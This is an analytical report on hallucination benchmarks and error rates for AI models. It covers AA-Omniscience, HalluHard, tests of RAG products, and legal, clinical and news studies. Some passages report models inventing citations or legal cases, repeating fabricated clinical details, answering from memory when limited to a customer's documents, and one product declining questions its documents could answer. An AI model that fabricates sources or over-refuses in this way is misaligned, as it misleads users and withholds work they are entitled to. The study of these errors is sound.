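In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the test with a new set of 3,000 questions. It removed questions that had become too easy, dropped 600 that it had published earlier, corrected ambiguous or faulty ones, and added new ones. Most models score lower on the new set, so its results aren't comparable with the old ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna grades each response against a reference answer.

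The main result is a net score from −100 to 100, with a penalty of L = 1. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that only four of 40 models scored above zero on the original version, and the best score was 13.

The table adds figures calculated from the published ones, with some rounding error. The last row leaves out partial answers.

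| Share | GPT-5.5, old set | Claude Fable 5.1, new set | Gemini 4 Carbon, new set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, of all questions | 57% | 68% | 59% |
| Wrong, of all questions | 37% | 22% | 5% |
| Partial or declined, of all questions | 6% | 10% | 37% |
| Hallucination rate as Artificial Analysis defines it | 86% | 69% | 11% |
| Error rate among answers | 39% | 24% | 7% |

Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy of any model on the new set, but it gives nearly five times as many wrong answers as Carbon. Carbon's error rate is low because it leaves more than a third of the questions without a full answer. If each wrong answer is penalized by more than about half a point, Carbon ranks first.

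Artificial Analysis also published a sample of the new questions. Across 86 models, net scores on the public and private questions correlated at 0.991 and differed by 0.2 points on average. This gives no sign that models had memorised the public questions, but the comparison was made at launch, when models had had little chance to do so.

#### Errors in reporting the rate

*Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) attributes that figure to version 1.1. Artificial Analysis lists Carbon at 11% and another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, at 4%, so Voss most likely reported Argon's rate as Carbon's. Carbon's share of wrong answers among all questions is also close to 4.2%, but the published scores imply that it is at least 4.3%. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) calls Carbon the model least likely to hallucinate, although Argon's rate is lower.

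In the same article, Voss reports that xAI's Grok 4.2 hallucinated on roughly 22% of complex questions. Artificial Analysis listed a version of Grok 4.20 at 22%, but as a share of the questions it failed to answer correctly. If this is the same figure, the model hallucinated on less than 22% of all questions.

#### A leaderboard that credits abstention

The benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues surveyed gave almost no credit for declining to answer. Artificial Analysis now gives such credit in its Intelligence Index, which ranks models on overall performance. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the index, and a low hallucination rate earns up to another 5%.

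For a model with Carbon's results, these weights imply a confidence threshold of about 58%. However, the hallucination rate's unusual denominator makes the incentive inconsistent. For a model with GPT-5.5's results, even a guaranteed correct answer to a question it used to decline would not raise the score, because the higher hallucination rate would cancel the gain in accuracy. Replacing the hallucination rate with the share of all questions answered wrongly would avoid this.

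### HalluHard: whether sources support the claims

HalluHard tests long answers in three-turn conversations. Its 950 opening questions cover legal cases, scientific research, medical guidelines and programming. A second model plays the user and writes a follow-up question after each of the first two answers. The prompts require the model under test to cite a source for every factual claim.

Outside programming, the judging system extracts individual claims and searches the web for evidence. It can open whole documents, including PDFs, while an earlier, widely used checker reads only the excerpts in search results. A claim counts as a hallucination if the cited source doesn't exist, has the wrong details or doesn't support the claim. In programming, the judge reads the whole response and marks it as a hallucination if the code installs, imports or calls something that doesn't exist.

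Fan and colleagues sampled five claims from each answer to 100 opening questions and their follow-ups, for up to 1,500 claims per subject. For programming, they judged all 600 responses. The table gives the rates for the two models they tested with and without web search.

| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
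| The same with search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| The same with search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |

The averages combine error rates per claim in three subjects with an error rate per response in the fourth, so Claude's averages of 60% and 30% aren't the chances that an answer contains an error. The error rates for GPT-5.2's legal claims and Claude's programming were slightly higher with search, but chance could explain the differences.

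#### Real sources that don't support the claim

For the research questions, Fan and colleagues reported faulty references separately from unsupported content.

| Model | Faulty references, without → with search | Unsupported content, without → with search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 28.1% → 6.4% | 73.8% → 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% → 7.0% | 83.9% → 29.5% |

Search reduced faulty references by about 80% for both Claude and GPT-5.2. It reduced unsupported content by 65% for Claude but only 30% for GPT-5.2. Finding a paper that exists is easier than confirming what it contains, especially because the models often couldn't open PDFs from the links they found.

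Claude also cited encyclopaedias and similar sources more often, while GPT-5.2 more often cited research papers. Some of Claude's advantage may therefore come from choosing sources that are easier to read. Someone who needs evidence from original papers might see a smaller difference.

People also misreport their sources. In a 2025 meta-analysis of studies of medical journals, Baethge and Jergas estimated that about 17% of statements citing another work misrepresented it, and that about half of those errors were serious. Claude's 29.5% with search is higher, but less than twice as high. The comparison is rough because the human writers chose their subjects and had time to read, while HalluHard's questions include obscure topics.

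#### How hard the questions are

Fan and colleagues tested models on specialised knowledge. Half of the research questions come from papers with 5 to 30 citations and half from papers with more than 1,000. They used only papers published up to 2023, so the models' training data could have included them. Another model wrote most of the research and medical questions, and experts in each subject reviewed them.

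Fan and colleagues asked models 350 short questions, some about little-known artworks and papers and others about ones the researchers had invented. Models declined to answer questions about the invented items more readily than questions about the obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that an obscure item leaves some trace in the training text, so a guess has a chance of being right. This fits Kalai and colleagues' argument about incentives, but the experiment doesn't establish that incentives cause the difference.

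GPT-5.2 declined more of these questions when it reasoned first, unlike the average reasoning model in AbstentionBench. Two DeepSeek models declined fewer. Reasoning also lowered GPT-5.2's error rate in the legal conversations, from 46.4% without reasoning to 28.8% at the lowest reasoning setting. The rate rose to 33.5% at the medium setting and fell to 25.7% at the highest. Claude Opus 4.5's error rate stayed at about 45% at all three settings, although its answers cited more sources as the effort increased.

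Errors also carry over within a conversation. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first answer reappeared in later ones. Error rates tended to rise from turn to turn in the subjects with citations but fell in programming, probably because the follow-up questions there dealt with narrower problems.

#### How reliable the judge is

Two postgraduate students spent about ten hours checking more than 120 claims from ten research answers. The judge matched their agreed verdict on 97.0% of references and 87.9% of content. The students agreed with each other on 92.5% of content, so some of the disagreement with the judge reflects claims that are hard to classify. Because the judge disagreed with the students on about one in eight claims about content, differences of a few points between models mean little. Nobody did the same check for legal or medical claims.

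### Products that search a customer's documents

Companies often connect a model to their own files so that it can look up an answer before replying, which is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (Do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) tested three such products in August 2026. The researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, which makes one of the products, but they released the answers and the judges' votes for others to audit.

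The test used the 1,000 questions in SimpleQA Verified and one web document collected for each. All three products searched these 1,000 documents, and every system answered each question three times. The scoring used a penalty of L = 4, which sets the confidence threshold at 80%. The products weren't told the scoring rule, so the test measures how they normally decide whether to answer.

For 18 of the questions, the documents turned out not to contain the answer. The researchers kept these questions as "canaries", which a product limited to its documents should decline to answer. They deducted 4 points for any answer to a canary, even a correct one.

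| System | Correct | Declined | Error rate among answers | Average score | Canaries answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 94.8% | 3.3% | 2.0% | 0.862 | 22.2% |
| Google Gemini | 96.8% | 0.2% | 3.0% | 0.793 | 98.1% |
| CustomGPT.ai | 86.6% | 11.1% | 2.5% | 0.767 | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.4 without documents | 28.6% | 16.0% | 66.0% | −1.933 | Exempt |

Access to the right documents cut the error rate among answers from 66% to 2% or 3%. That is close to a best case because the documents covered 98.2% of the questions, and each question had a short, settled answer. A company's own files may contain old versions and contradictions, and may not answer some questions.

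In 54 canary attempts, Gemini gave 53 answers and got 20 of them wrong (38%), compared with an error rate of 3% over the whole test. OpenAI's product gave 12 answers and got 6 wrong, and CustomGPT.ai's gave 9 and got 3 wrong. The canaries included only 18 different questions, too few to distinguish the results of OpenAI and CustomGPT.ai statistically.

Gemini would have scored about 0.85 if its correct canary answers had counted as correct. Whether they should count depends on the customer. A law firm may want answers only from its own files, because an answer from the model's memory has no source to check it against. For someone who only wants to know a fact, a correct answer from memory is just as useful.

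CustomGPT.ai's caution also led it to decline questions that its documents could answer. The table implies a rate of nearly 10%, compared with about 2% for OpenAI. In earlier trial runs, a third of its failures were abstentions on questions for which it had already retrieved the answer. Its abstention rate is still striking because, through an oversight, it was the only one of the three products not instructed to decline when the documents had no answer.

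Three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google judged each answer against the reference answer without seeing which product had written it. They were unanimous 98.9% of the time. Each judge was from the same model family as one of the products, but leaving out OpenAI's judge didn't change the ranking. OpenAI's product came first at every penalty from 1 to 9. Its lead over Gemini narrowly missed statistical significance after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

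### Developers' own figures

Developers can measure errors on questions that users actually ask, as well as on benchmark questions that researchers choose. For its GPT-5 system card, a safety report from August 2025, OpenAI measured errors in a sample of ChatGPT conversations with web browsing turned on. A judge model with web access listed the factual claims in each response and checked them.

| Model | False claims, of all claims | Responses with a major factual error |
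|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% |
| GPT-5 without reasoning | 9.6% | 11.6% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 4.5% | 4.8% |

These rates are far below HalluHard's because most people ask about better-known subjects and OpenAI didn't require each claim to match a citation. o3's error rate also depended on the measure. The model hallucinated on 33% of the PersonQA questions described earlier, but only 12.7% of its claims to ordinary users were false.

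OpenAI had people check the judge's verdicts, and they agreed with 75%. The company examined the disagreements and concluded that the judge had often found errors that people missed. Even so, a judge whose verdicts differ from people's on a quarter of claims can't measure a false-claim rate of 4.5% very precisely. The comparison between models is more reliable if the judge makes similar mistakes on all of them.

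Some newer announcements don't give an error rate. According to Tom's Hardware, Google claims that Gemini 4 Carbon cuts unsupported claims by twice as much as Argon did. Readers can't calculate how likely a claim is to be unsupported from this comparison without knowing the starting rate and the questions used in the test.

### Legal research and court filings

*Hallucination-Free?*, by Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), is the most detailed independent test of legal research products. It tested products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters that search legal databases before answering, using more than 200 questions. The products hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions, compared with 43% for GPT-4 without access to those databases.

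The researchers judged the answers by hand and counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that didn't support it. The second kind of error is dangerous in law, because a lawyer who confirms only that the case exists will not notice it. The questions included false premises and recent changes in the law, so the results probably overstate the error rate on routine work. The tests date from 2024, and the products have changed since. No lawyers answered the same questions, so the results can't be compared with a human error rate.

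HalluHard, by Fan and colleagues, takes 200 of its 250 legal questions from this study. GPT-5.2's error rate on the legal questions is 33.5%, which is close to the worst result from 2024. But that rate is a share of claims, whereas the 2024 figure is a share of answers, so comparing them can't show whether legal answers have improved.

Newer tests grade whole pieces of work. Artificial Analysis runs a version of a benchmark from the legal software company Harvey, using 120 private tasks from 24 practice areas. A panel of three judge models checks each document against a list of criteria and the source files. A task scores zero if the document has a material hallucination, even if it meets every other criterion. This suits legal work better than scoring the percentage of correct claims, because one invented case can discredit an entire filing.

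When such errors go unnoticed, they can end up in court filings. Voss reports that by June 2026 a public tracker had identified 1,598 US cases involving citations invented by AI, up from about 200 a year earlier. Voss doesn't name the tracker, so the total is hard to verify. In one case, two lawyers had to pay more than $110,000 after submitting 15 nonexistent cases and eight invented quotations.

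Even an exact count wouldn't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers wrote with AI or how many invented citations went undetected. The eightfold rise doesn't imply that models became less accurate, since it could come from greater use of AI, closer checking by judges and opposing lawyers, or better reporting. The cases do show that professional review often fails, because every one of these documents went through somebody responsible for checking it.

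### Clinical studies

Clinical error rates also depend on whether researchers tested ordinary work or tried to provoke mistakes. Asgari and colleagues (2025, *npj Digital Medicine*) had clinicians examine 12,999 sentences in consultation notes written by a model. The clinicians found unsupported content in 1.47% of the sentences and judged that 44% of those errors could affect diagnosis or treatment if uncorrected. The notes also omitted 3.45% of the relevant content.

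The model had the full conversation, so the task was easier than answering from memory. The researchers varied the prompts and the note-writing process, and report that the best versions made fewer serious errors than earlier studies had found in notes written by people. Those earlier studies used different consultations and reviewers. Several of the researchers worked for a company that sells note-writing software.

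Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025, *Communications Medicine*) wrote 300 short patient cases, each containing one invented detail, such as a disease or laboratory test that doesn't exist, and had physicians validate them. Six models repeated or elaborated on the invented detail in 50% to 82% of responses. Instructing the models to use only verified information lowered the average rate from 66% to 44%, and GPT-4o's rate from 53% to 23%.

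The 66% rate doesn't describe normal use, because a doctor's notes rarely contain an imaginary disease. The study is better evidence about what happens after someone else makes a mistake, such as mistyping a drug name. Voss cites rates above 60% for clinical and legal settings without naming the studies. Rates that high are plausible for a test like this one but misleading as estimates for everyday work.

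*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) reports on 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics in Nairobi. Some of the clinicians had a tool based on GPT-4o that reviewed their notes and warned of possible mistakes. Independent physicians rated a sample of the visits and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

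OpenAI took part in this study, and the results don't give the model's own error rate. A warning system can be wrong quite often and still help, as long as clinicians ignore most of its bad advice. But the patients were real and nobody selected them for difficulty, so the result is more relevant to ordinary practice than a score on written cases.

### News and public information

In October 2025, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to news questions. Voronoi, a site for data graphics, reports that the assistants misrepresented news content in 45% of cases.

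The 45% covers any answer with at least one significant problem in accuracy, sourcing, context or the separation of opinion from fact. The journalists found serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, in 31% of answers, and major accuracy problems in 20%. The 20% is the better figure to compare with the factual error rates above, although it includes outdated information. Results differed widely between assistants, and Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing.

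The broadcasters chose questions that a news audience might ask rather than obscure ones, but the questions covered current events, where a correct answer can become false within days. The judges had professional knowledge of the stories, but they worked for publishers whose material the assistants use, and some of the criteria reflect how publishers want assistants to credit their work. The study didn't apply the same criteria to journalists' articles, so it doesn't show whether a person who reads the news directly would be better informed.

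For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, staff at Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked several leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. They graded responses to 22 questions by hand for accuracy, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. The questions ranged from simple facts to disputed subjects such as voter identification and support for asylum seekers.

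The chatbots answered many of the questions accurately, and none repeated the main false claims circulating about the more sensitive subjects. Some gave outdated figures or policies as current. Several described rules that apply in only one UK nation as if they applied across the UK. A grader needs to know where the user lives to judge such an answer, because it can be true in England but false in Scotland.

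Twenty-two questions are too few to estimate a general error rate, and asking each one every day doesn't make the set more representative. The repetition does show whether a chatbot gives the same answer to the same question from one day to the next, which most benchmarks don't measure. AA-Omniscience asks each of its 3,000 questions only once, and its average can be stable even if many individual answers would change on a second attempt. Such changes matter to users because someone who asks a chatbot whether they need identification to vote usually asks only once.
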